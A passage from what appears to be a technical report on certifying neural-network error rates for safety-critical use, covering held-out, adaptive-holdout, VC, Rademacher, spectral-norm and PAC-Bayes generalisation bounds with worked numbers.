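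Kawaguchi and colleagues calculate their figures with δ = 0.1 and 10,000 validation examples, the usual size of the held-out sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report an allowance of 6.94 percentage points in the worst case, where C = 1 and γ² = 1. The formula gives this value for a billion candidate models and 7.94 points for a trillion. With γ² = 0.0025, the allowance for a billion models falls to 0.49 points.

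Neither figure quite suits a certifier. The worst case is too pessimistic, since the variance of a yes-or-no error can't exceed 0.25, and Hoeffding's bound with the same billion candidates gives 3.4 points. The 0.49 figure is optimistic, because the formula requires the variance limit to hold for every candidate. For yes-or-no errors, a variance of 0.0025 corresponds to a true risk of about 0.25%, so a team that assumes this limit for all its candidates has already assumed most of what it wanted to show. The exact limit and the empirical Bernstein bound don't require this assumption.

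Still, even the pessimistic figure is far from vacuous. Kawaguchi and colleagues emphasise that a small validation error guarantees good performance on new data regardless of the network's capacity, its stability or any other property that theorists have studied. Because the bound doesn't depend on these properties, it can't explain why training produced a network that generalises. They list guarantees on the risk and insight to guide the search for models as separate roles for theory, and they look for insight by analysing training data. They suggest that deep learning works partly because people use a validation set to search for good models. They consider it an open problem how human judgement finds good designs without trying an enormous number of them.

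### When each choice depends on earlier scores

The union bound requires a list of candidate models chosen without using the validation data. In practice a team looks at the validation scores, changes the network and scores it again, as Balduzzi and colleagues did in their four training experiments. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that the set of candidates, F, must then contain every model the search could have reached, not only those it visited.

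An invented example shows how much this matters. A team builds 1,000 models that guess at random whether an image contains a runway. The two answers are equally common, so each model has a true risk of 50%. On 10,000 held-out images, some models score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The team reverses the answers of the models that scored below 50% and lets all 1,000 vote. Each model is now right slightly more than half the time on those images, and the vote is right on about 60% of them. On new images the vote is still right only half the time. The gap is ten points, whereas the union bound for 1,001 fixed models gives 2.4 points.

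The final vote depended on 1,000 scores, each of which led to one of two actions, so the team could have ended with any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ votes. Setting M to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gives an ε of 18.7 points, which is large enough to cover the gap.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses this problem for machine learning competitions, in which participants submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public ranking. Each new submission may depend on all earlier scores, so Hoeffding's bound no longer applies to it. On the ranking used by Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. If the submissions were fixed in advance, it would grow only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

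The remedies limit how much the scores reveal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if the answers a team receives fit into b bits, the probability of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. Ten pass-or-fail answers therefore loosen the bound about as much as testing 1,000 fixed candidates. The bound loosens less if one of the two answers is rare. In 1,000 checks with at most three failures, there are about 167 million possible sequences of answers instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and Hoeffding's ε for the final model is 3.4 points. The paper's SparseValidate algorithm applies this idea by no longer answering once it reaches a set number of failures.

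Their better-known algorithm, Thresholdout, is also called the reusable holdout. The team may study the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. The team submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its average loss on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training average. The team learns only that the model has not noticeably overfitted.
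3. Otherwise the algorithm returns the held-out average, again with random noise, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the algorithm gives no more answers.

The noise ensures differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect personal records. Replacing any one held-out image barely changes the probability of any answer, so the team can't fit its next model to individual images. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of models a team may check can grow exponentially with the size n of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitting hypotheses as a weakness and proposes an alternative for confirming hypotheses before publication.

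The guarantee has an impressive rate of growth but is of little use at the scale of an aviation project. For 1,000 models, an accuracy of one percentage point, 99% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem's constants require about 200 million held-out images. Hoeffding's bound requires about 61,000 at the same accuracy and confidence if the 1,000 models are fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over the best possible ones, so the true requirement is lower, but nobody could rely on that in a safety case.

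Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It releases a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Because a score between 0 and 1 can improve by a full step only a limited number of times, there are few possible sequences of answers. The error of the best score is then of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order (log(k)/n)^(1/2).

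For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test images, their theorem gives an error bound of about 16 percentage points at 99% confidence, even with the best choice of step size. The Ladder also gives no reliable score for submissions that fail to improve on the previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when participants use several accounts, the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several suppliers who share one test set and compare their scores would create the same problem.

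These guarantees cover the worst case, including teams that try to extract the labels from their scores, which ordinary teams don't do. Even so, a certifier who wants a proven bound gets a far smaller ε from a fresh test set used once than from either algorithm.

### Choosing a threshold

Many networks have a setting that developers choose after training. Suppose the runway network gives no answer when its confidence score is below a threshold, and the requirements allow wrong answers on at most 1% of all images. A higher threshold prevents more errors but leaves the pilot without guidance more often.

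In 2021, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed Learn then Test, a general method for such choices. The developers list the possible thresholds in advance. For each one, they use held-out images to test the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds 1%. They may use any threshold for which they reject this hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, no threshold that passes has a true risk above 1%.

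The developers can use a union bound to correct for testing several thresholds. With 10,000 images, 100 thresholds and δ = 0.01, a threshold then passes if the network gives at most about 65 wrong answers. Alternatively, they can test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stop at the first that fails. This lets them use the full δ for every test, which raises the limit to about 77 wrong answers. The procedure is valid because they can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

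Some problems have a structure that makes a correction unnecessary. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) studies networks that return the set of all labels above a probability threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add labels, so each example has a single cut-off at which its correct label enters the set. Choosing the threshold therefore reduces to learning a classifier with one adjustable number. The corrected conformal ranges of the previous section have the same structure.

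### Looking at results before the test ends

All the limits above assume that the developers fix the number of test images in advance. If they recalculate the exact limit after every image and stop as soon as it is good enough, they give a bad network many chances to pass by luck.

Evaluators who plan J looks at the data can use δ/J for each. If the number of looks is unlimited, they can use δ/(j(j + 1)) for the j-th look (δ/2 for the first, δ/6 for the second), because these values add up to δ. Maurer and Pontil mention that other researchers have used empirical Bernstein bounds in this way to derive rules for when to stop sampling.

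An approach that needs fewer test images goes back to Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s and an inequality that Ville proved in 1939. Suppose the developers want to show that the true risk is below 0.1%, and hope that it is 0.02%. They start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.9998/0.999 after each right answer, and multiply it by 0.0002/0.001, or one fifth, after each error. Each factor is the probability of that outcome if the true risk is 0.02%, divided by its probability if the true risk is 0.1%. If the true risk is 0.1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The developers can therefore check the score after every image and claim success as soon as it reaches 100.

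This takes about 5,750 images if there are no errors, compared with 4,603 for a test of fixed size, and each error adds about 2,000. However, a single error doesn't end the test, and the developers don't have to decide in advance how many images to collect. They can check the results repeatedly as long as the network stays fixed. If they retrain it during the test, the score must start again at 1 on new images.

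### The cost in data, and cross-validation

Withholding test images from training is a greater loss when the collection is small. A test set of 10,000 images uses 1% of a million labelled images but half of 20,000. The developers also can't add the test images to the training set afterwards and keep the bound, because it doesn't apply to the retrained network.

When data is scarce, a team can get more from it by combining bounds based on training data with bounds based on a held-out set. Langford's *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds* presents a technique for doing this. In the simplest combination, the team calculates each bound with failure probability δ/2 and uses the smaller.

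Cross-validation uses every image for both training and testing. The developers divide their images into, say, ten parts, train ten networks that each leave out a different part, and test each network on the part left out of its training. The average of the ten error rates is a popular estimate, but it describes networks trained on nine tenths of the data, not the final network, which the developers train on all of it.

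The ten results also depend on one another because any two of the training sets overlap heavily, so the total number of errors doesn't follow a binomial distribution. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) showed experimentally that the binomial distribution underestimates the spread of cross-validation results. Langford found only weak general guarantees for some variants of cross-validation, and stronger ones for particular algorithms such as nearest neighbours, which labels a new example according to the most similar known ones.

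Hoeffding's argument gives a guarantee for the average of the ten networks, but the sample size in the bound is the number of images in a single part. With 10,000 images split into ten parts, that number is 1,000, and ε at 99% confidence is 4.8 percentage points instead of 1.5. *Small Sample Inference for Generalization Error in Classification Using the CUD Bound* (2012) reviews other ways to construct confidence limits without a test set. Several of them treat the estimate as if it had come from an independent test set, although the independence this requires is missing.

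Blum and Hardt point out that competition organisers can't use cross-validation, because they receive only a list of answers and can't retrain the model on other data. A regulator who receives a frozen network can't retrain it either, and so can't use cross-validation.

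## Theory of bounds from the size of the model class

Complexity-based bounds start from the training error. Developers can't put that error into the formulas for held-out data, because training errors don't behave like tosses of a biased coin.

### Why training errors are not coin tosses

Training in effect searches a huge collection of coins for one whose tosses have already come out well.

Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten heads, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. Anyone who picks out that person afterwards and treats the ten heads as a fresh experiment will wrongly conclude that the coin is biased. An extreme case in machine learning is a model that stores its training images with their labels, which gives it zero training error, but can only guess the labels of new images.

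Kawaguchi and colleagues call this dependence of the model on its own data a primary challenge in analysing the generalisation gap. The classical solution is uniform convergence. Let F be the set of all models that training could return, which for a given network design means every possible setting of the weights. The trained model f̂ belongs to F, so its gap can't exceed the worst gap in F:

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) ≤ sup { R(f) − R̂(f) : f in F },

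where sup stands for the largest value (strictly, the least upper limit). The right-hand side doesn't depend on how training chose f̂. If the worst gap in F is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of the trained model is too. The developers must fix F before they see the data, and the bound has to cover models that training would never choose. If the design can express the model that memorises its images and guesses on the rest, that model counts as well.

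Uniform convergence also justifies minimising the training error. *Generalization*, a chapter of university course notes from 2024, shows that if every model in F has a training error within ε of its true risk, then the model with the lowest training error has a true risk at most 2ε above that of the best model in F.

### Counting the models

When F is finite, the proof is the one for choosing among M candidates on held-out data, with all of F as the list of candidates. If |F| is the number of models, the union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in F has a gap of at most

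ε = √( (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Consider a network with one million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, and 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10. It takes 32 million bits to write down one setting of the weights, so F contains up to 2 to the power of 32 million models, and ln |F| is about 22.2 million. With δ = 0.01,

ε = √( (22,200,000 + 4.6) / 100,000 ) ≈ 14.9.

The bound is therefore vacuous, because it allows the true error rate to exceed the training error by 1,490 percentage points. The confidence parameter hardly matters, since it contributes only 4.6 to a sum of 22 million. The table shows how short a model's description must be for smaller values of ε, again with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01.

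| Bits needed to specify a model | Example | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million | One million 32-bit weights | 14.9 |
| 1 million | One million weights of one bit each | 2.6 |
| 144,000 | 4,500 32-bit weights | 1.0 |
| About 1,400 | 44 32-bit weights | 0.10 |
| About 8 | A choice among 220 models | 0.01 |

To get an ε of 0.1 without shrinking the network, the team would need about 1.1 billion training examples.

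This count overcounts the functions in the class, because different weights can give the same function. For example, reordering the 1,000 units of a layer, together with their connections, does not change the output. Correcting for these reorderings divides the count by at most 1,000!, which lowers ln |F| by only about 5,900 out of 22 million. Much shorter descriptions are possible only if the trained network has some regularity that a compression method can use. The next section covers compression.

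### VC dimension

If the weights are real numbers, F is infinite and the formula gives no bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem around 1970 by counting patterns of answers instead of models. On m given inputs, classifiers with two possible answers can produce at most 2ᵐ patterns, however many settings of the weights there are.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definitions. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of patterns of yes/no answers that the class can produce on any m inputs. The class shatters a set of m inputs if it can produce all 2ᵐ patterns on that set. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of rules "answer yes if the image is brighter than t", where t can be any number, shatters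 any single image but no pair, because no choice of t gives yes for the darker image and no for the brighter one. Its VC dimension is therefore 1.

To see why patterns are enough, imagine a second set of n examples from the same distribution. If a model's true risk is far above its training error, its error on the second set is probably far above it too. This comparison involves only 2n inputs, so the union bound has to cover at most Π(2n) patterns. Once m exceeds d, the growth function is at most (em/d)ᵈ, which grows far more slowly than 2ᵐ. Tsilivis and Zou (2023), in *On the Generalization of Neural Networks*, state the resulting bound up to a constant, as √( ln(n/d) / (n/d) ). A common textbook version with explicit constants is

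R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( 2d ln(en/d) / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this gives 0.1 for a VC dimension of about 25 and becomes vacuous at about 9,100.

Neural networks have far larger VC dimensions. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues study networks of ReLU units, the most common kind, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. For W weights in L layers, they prove that the largest possible VC dimension lies between

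c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W

for some constants c and C. The two limits are of the same order for any realistic network. For U units the VC dimension is at most of order WU, and some networks reach this. Weights near the input raise the upper limit more than weights near the output, because more layers follow them.

The lower limit comes from a network design that uses its weights as a memory. The first layer selects one weight, and the later layers read off one of its binary digits. With n weights of m digits each, the network can store any labels for mn inputs. According to the formula for this design, a network with eight layers and one million weights shatters about 10 million inputs. Although nobody would use this design to find runways, a bound based only on the numbers of weights and layers must cover it.

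### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension describes the worst possible set of inputs and ignores the size of the weights. Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of the inputs and can take account of size. For n examples, draw n random signs σᵢ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the model whose losses match the signs best:

Rad(F) = E[ sup { (1/n) · Σ σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) : f in F } ].

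The expectation runs over the signs and the examples. Rademacher complexity thus measures how well the class can fit pure noise. It is zero for a single fixed model, which can match random signs only by luck. For a loss between 0 and 1, Kawaguchi and colleagues quote the bound

sup { R(f) − R̂(f) : f in F } ≤ 2 Rad(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The signs come from the comparison with an imaginary second data set. Swapping a training example with its counterpart in the second set reverses the sign of the difference between their losses, and because both come from the same distribution, random swaps don't change the probabilities. If a class of two-way classifiers can fit every labelling of the training inputs, Rad(F) is ½ and the bound is vacuous.

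*Generalization* shows that if a linear classifier's weight vector has length at most B and every input has length at most r, the complexity of the classifier's raw scores is at most Br/√n. The number of weights doesn't appear, so a linear model with a million small weights can have a low complexity. The same chapter gives a simple extension to ReLU networks of L layers, (2B)ᴸ · r/√n, where B now limits the size of each layer's weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This bound grows exponentially with depth. With B = r = 1, ten layers and 50,000 examples, it is already 4.6.

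### The spectral-norm bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a finer bound of this kind. It depends on the classification margin, so it is smaller for networks that separate the classes decisively. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network f and every γ > 0 satisfy

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + Õ( ‖X‖ · S · ln w / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) ),

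where Õ hides a constant and logarithmic factors, and the spectral complexity S is

S = ( ∏ ρᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_σ ) · ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ )^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The terms measure the following:

- R̂_γ(f) is at most the share of training examples with a classification margin of γ or less. It counts answers that are right but not decisive enough as errors.
- ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all inputs. It grows like √n, so for fixed S and γ the whole term shrinks like 1/√n.
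- ‖Aᵢ‖_σ, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer i can stretch its input. ρᵢ is the corresponding factor for the layer's nonlinear function and equals 1 for ReLU. Their product over all layers limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by one unit.
- ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ adds up, unit by unit, how far the weights of layer i lie from a reference matrix Mᵢ, which the developers choose in advance. It can be zero, or the identity for designs whose layers mostly pass their input on.
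- w is the width of the widest layer and appears only in a logarithm.

The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite set of representative networks, chosen so that every network's scores are close to those of some representative. The spectral norms limit how much the later layers amplify a small error in an earlier one. If a network classifies an image with a wide margin, a small change in its scores doesn't alter the answer, so fewer representatives are enough.

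Dividing by γ is necessary because scores have no natural scale. Doubling all the weights in the last layer changes no answers, but it doubles the scores, S and the classification margins, so S/γ stays the same.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested the idea on AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The product of the spectral norms followed the gap between test and training error closely, but it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed this growth. Networks trained on random labels had much smaller normalised margins than networks trained on the true ones, so the measure reflected the difficulty of the task. The researchers used the bound to compare margin distributions, not to calculate the guaranteed error rate that a certifier would need. The bound doesn't give that rate as stated, because Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors.

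Researchers have since extended bounds of this general type to other designs. *Generalization* cites Trauger and Tewari (2024), whose bounds for transformers, the design behind language models, don't depend on the length of the input. It also cites Cheng, Huang and Ma (2025) on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step.

### Networks can fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained standard image classifiers twice each, once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same images, network and training settings. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). An MLP is a plain network without the special structure of an image classifier.

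| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

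The small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights, or 33 for each training image. When the researchers randomised some of the labels in the ten-class dataset, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of guessing. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

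Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs with d numbers each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 103,000 weights are enough.

A bound that depends only on the network design and the number of examples has the same value for true and random labels. Like the stability bound, it must therefore be at least about 0.9, although the Inception network's gap on the true labels was only 0.14. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity are no tighter, because it measures how well the class fits random signs, and these networks fit them almost perfectly.

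Restricting the weights gives a smaller class with lower complexity, but the weight decay in ordinary use was too weak to solve the problem. With it, Inception and the MLPs still fitted the random labels, although AlexNet did not. On the true labels, removing weight decay changed Inception's test accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Kawaguchi and colleagues reply that the experiments don't contradict the theory. The theorems cover a whole set of distributions and data sets, and they are tight for the worst of these. The gap of one particular network depends only on that network, its training data and the distribution, not on the other weights the same design could have had. A rich class therefore permits a large gap but doesn't cause one. They prove that even linear models with more weights than examples can fit any labels and can also reach a test error close to zero with arbitrarily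 large weights, which shows that low complexity, though sufficient for a small gap, isn't necessary.

The objection does not apply to the spectral-norm bound, because its value depends on the trained weights. The bound still uses uniform convergence, but over nested classes of increasing complexity, each with its own share of δ. The ε for a trained network is that of the smallest class containing it, and a network trained on random labels falls in a larger class. Even so, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concluded that no one had yet satisfactorily explained why large networks generalise.

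### Uniform convergence over the models that training finds

A bound based on the size of the model class might be useful if the class is small enough. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined the limits of this idea. They began by measuring existing bounds on networks with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They varied the number of training images, n, and stopped training when the network classified 99% of them with a margin of at least 10.

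The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the spectral-norm bound grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). With ten times as much data, the test error would fall by a factor of 2.7 while the bound would rise by a factor of about 5 or more. These networks updated their weights after every image, and the mismatch between bound and test error was smaller with larger batches.

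They then defined the class most favourable to the bound, which is the smallest class F that covers the trained model with the required probability. To form F, they discarded a share δ of all data sets and kept only the models that the training algorithm returns on the rest. They constructed a problem in which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label y = ±1, and a very large number of noise coordinates. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The signal part of the weights then points in the right direction, and the noise part is a sum of the training examples' noise. The classifier is right when its score, multiplied by y, is positive. With the constants that Nagarajan and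 Kolter chose, this product is approximately

- 4 + 32 = 36 on a training example, because the weights contain that example's own noise;
- 4 on a new example, whose noise is almost unrelated to the weights;
- 4 − 32 = −28 on a training example with the sign of its noise reversed.

The classifier is therefore right on nearly all new inputs. But if someone reverses the noise in the entire training set, it gets every example wrong. The reversed set is just as probable as the original, since the noise is symmetric. For small δ, discarding a share δ of data sets can't remove one member of every such pair, so for some classifier in F, the reversed training set remains. A two-sided uniform convergence bound must cover the difference between that classifier's true risk, which is close to 0, and its 100% error on the reversed set. If the true risk is 1%, ε is at least 0.99.

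Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, and the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities would hardly affect new inputs, but they would make uniform convergence fail.

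Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge limits to their result. Uniform convergence could still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, a caveat repeated in Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). The result also applies only to bounds that limit the gap between measured error and true risk in both directions. In the linear example, the error on the reversed data set is far above the true risk, whereas a certifier worries about a true risk far above the measured error. A bound in that direction alone could avoid the problem, but Nagarajan and Kolter say that existing techniques bound both. Finally, the examples prove that uniform convergence can fail, but not that it fails for every network.

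### No bound is tight in every case

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 networks, and some failed badly. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that there is a limit to what better proofs or measures can achieve. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every training algorithm and every distribution.

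Their main theorem concerns any estimate of the true risk that uses only the training set, the trained model and the model class. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such estimate is always accurate to better than about 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Take d inputs that the class shatters, and choose their correct labels at random. The training set shows at most half of them.
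2. One algorithm returns a model that happens to be right on all d inputs. Its true risk is 0.
3. Another algorithm picks at random among the models that fit the training set. It is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its true risk is at least about 1/4.
4. Both algorithms return a model that fits the training set perfectly, and nothing in the model or the data shows which algorithm produced it. Any estimate is therefore off by at least about 1/8 in one of the two cases.

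If an estimate works for algorithms that happen to be right, it fails on roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution in this setting. Gastpar and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the inputs are ordinary photographs, as long as nobody assumes anything about how the labels relate to them.

Gastpar and colleagues also prove that, even when the training algorithm is known, there is a trade-off between learning well and estimating how well it has learned. Suppose an algorithm learns a certain group of functions well, and returns a function from this group whenever one fits the training data. A function outside the group may fit the same data and be the correct one. In one example with 11 labels, the true risk is always either 0 or about 0.91. Any estimate of it is then off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4 for some distributions, which is only slightly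 better than choosing between the two values at random.

Gastpar and colleagues believe that the main theorem covers VC, Rademacher and spectral-norm bounds for large networks, but they acknowledge that others may disagree. A critic could argue that their definition of an overparameterised setting, in which no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration, doesn't fit the cases of interest. A critic could also argue that uniform tightness isn't important, because anyone can calculate a bound for a trained network and check whether it is tight.

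The second reply is convincing for certification. An applicant needs a small ε for one network and one distribution, and if a valid bound gives a small ε there, it doesn't matter that the same formula is loose elsewhere. The theorem still shows that a bound without further assumptions will be loose for many networks that perform well.

The theorem does not apply to held-out bounds, because they use additional data. In the argument above, a few dozen fresh examples would be enough to distinguish a true risk of 0 from one of 1/4. Gastpar and colleagues mention this exception but regard a validation set as an after-the-fact measurement that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises.

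### Bounds that assume more

Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to get a uniformly tight bound from training data. Researchers can state which distributions the bound is meant to be tight for, or they can assume enough about the training algorithm to rule out the trade-off. A trivial example of the second approach is an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model. Its training error is an ordinary held-out error, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

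Uniform stability is a less trivial assumption about the algorithm, but the random-label experiments rule out a useful value of β for ordinary network training. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe another assumption, called robustness. Divide the space of possible examples into K cells, fixed in advance, and suppose that the loss varies by at most ζ between a training example and any other example in the same cell. For a loss between 0 and 1,

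|R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)| ≤ ζ + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root stays below 0.1 only if K is at most about 350. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and even splitting each number's range in half gives 2³⁰⁷² cells. The bound can be useful only if real images occupy very few of these cells and developers know in advance which ones.

Assumptions about the distribution raise a similar difficulty. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, classify bounds by what they assume about the data and the algorithm, and list seven properties that a good prediction of the error should have. It should follow the true error when the data set, the number of examples, the network design or the training method changes, and it should be close to the true error, quick to compute and rigorous. They note that the right compromise between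 these properties depends on the application. An engineer choosing between designs might accept an unproven measure that ranks them correctly, but a certifier needs a proof whose assumptions the applicant can justify. A mathematical assumption about how the labels of all future runway images depend on their pixels is hard to justify.

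## Theory of bounds from the trained network: PAC-Bayes and compression

The finite-class bound has the same ε for every model, because the union bound gives each model an equal share of δ. The shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, developers can give each model f a weight Q₀(f), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow the bound for f to fail with probability δ · Q₀(f). The total probability of failure is still at most δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f then satisfies

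R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( (ln(1/Q₀(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The allowance, ε, now depends on which model training returns. Valle-Pérez and Louis liken the choice of weights to a bet on which models training is likely to return. Suppose developers spread half of the total weight evenly over 1,000 models and the other half over millions of others. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, ε is 1.1 percentage points if training returns one of the 1,000 and larger if it returns any other model. As long as the developers choose the weights before they see the data, the bound holds even if they choose badly, though it will be looser.

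### The PAC-Bayes theorem

If the weights of a network can be any real numbers, each exact setting normally has probability zero, and ln(1/Q₀) is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoids this by working with probability distributions over the weights:

- The prior Q₀ is a distribution that developers fix without using the data on which they will compute the bound.
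- The posterior Q is the distribution that training produces. It may depend on the data in any way, and despite its name it doesn't have to follow from the prior by Bayes' rule.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) is the average of ln(Q(w)/Q₀(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if Q favours weights that were improbable under Q₀.

A randomised network draws new weights from Q for every image. Its true risk R(Q) and its empirical risk R̂(Q) are averages over these draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, all posteriors Q satisfy

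kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Here kl, the function of two error rates in Langford's held-out bound, is written in lower case to distinguish it from the divergence between distributions over weights. Langford and Seeger introduced the theorem in 2001 and Maurer improved it slightly in 2004, according to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025).

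The proof has four steps:

1. For one fixed network, the average of exp(n · kl(R̂‖R)) over all possible data sets is at most 2√n.
2. This remains true after averaging over networks drawn from the prior, because the prior doesn't depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, the prior average for the actual data set is at most 2√n/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖Q₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under Q₀. Setting φ = n · kl(R̂‖R) replaces the prior with the posterior, and the divergence is the price.
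4. Because kl is convex, the kl between the two average error rates is at most the average kl. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Only step 2 involves chance, and it comes before the developers choose Q. They can therefore look at the data and pick whichever posterior gives the best bound.

### From divergence to a certified error

The KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart is d²/(2σ²). For independent weights, the divergences add up. Suppose a network has a million weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and training moves each mean by about 0.0045. Each weight then contributes about 0.001 nats, and the total is about 1,000 nats.

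Suppose this network has 50,000 training images and an average training error of 2%, and that δ = 0.01. The right-hand side of the theorem is then (1,000 + 10.7)/50,000 = 0.0202. The certified error is the largest p for which kl(0.02‖p) is at most 0.0202. The kl is 0.019 at p = 6% and 0.026 at p = 7%, so the certified error lies between them, and a numerical search gives 6.2%.

Replacing kl with the smaller expression 2(p − q)² gives an explicit formula, R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √B, where B is half the right-hand side of the theorem. As with held-out bounds, this formula is much looser than the kl version when error rates are low. The table shows both bounds for the same training error, number of images and δ.

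| KL(Q‖Q₀), in nats | Certified error, inverting the kl | Certified error, explicit formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 34% |
| 50,000 | 67% | 73% |

The number of weights doesn't appear in the theorem, so a network with a billion weights can have a small bound if the divergence between its posterior and the prior is small compared with the number of images.

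### Training a network to minimise the bound

Because the theorem holds for all posteriors at once, developers can use the bound itself as the training objective. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers, building on earlier work by Langford and Caruana and by Dziugaite and Roy. Their procedure works as follows:

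1. Choose the prior. In the simplest version, each weight has a Gaussian distribution centred on its random starting value, and all weights share one standard deviation.
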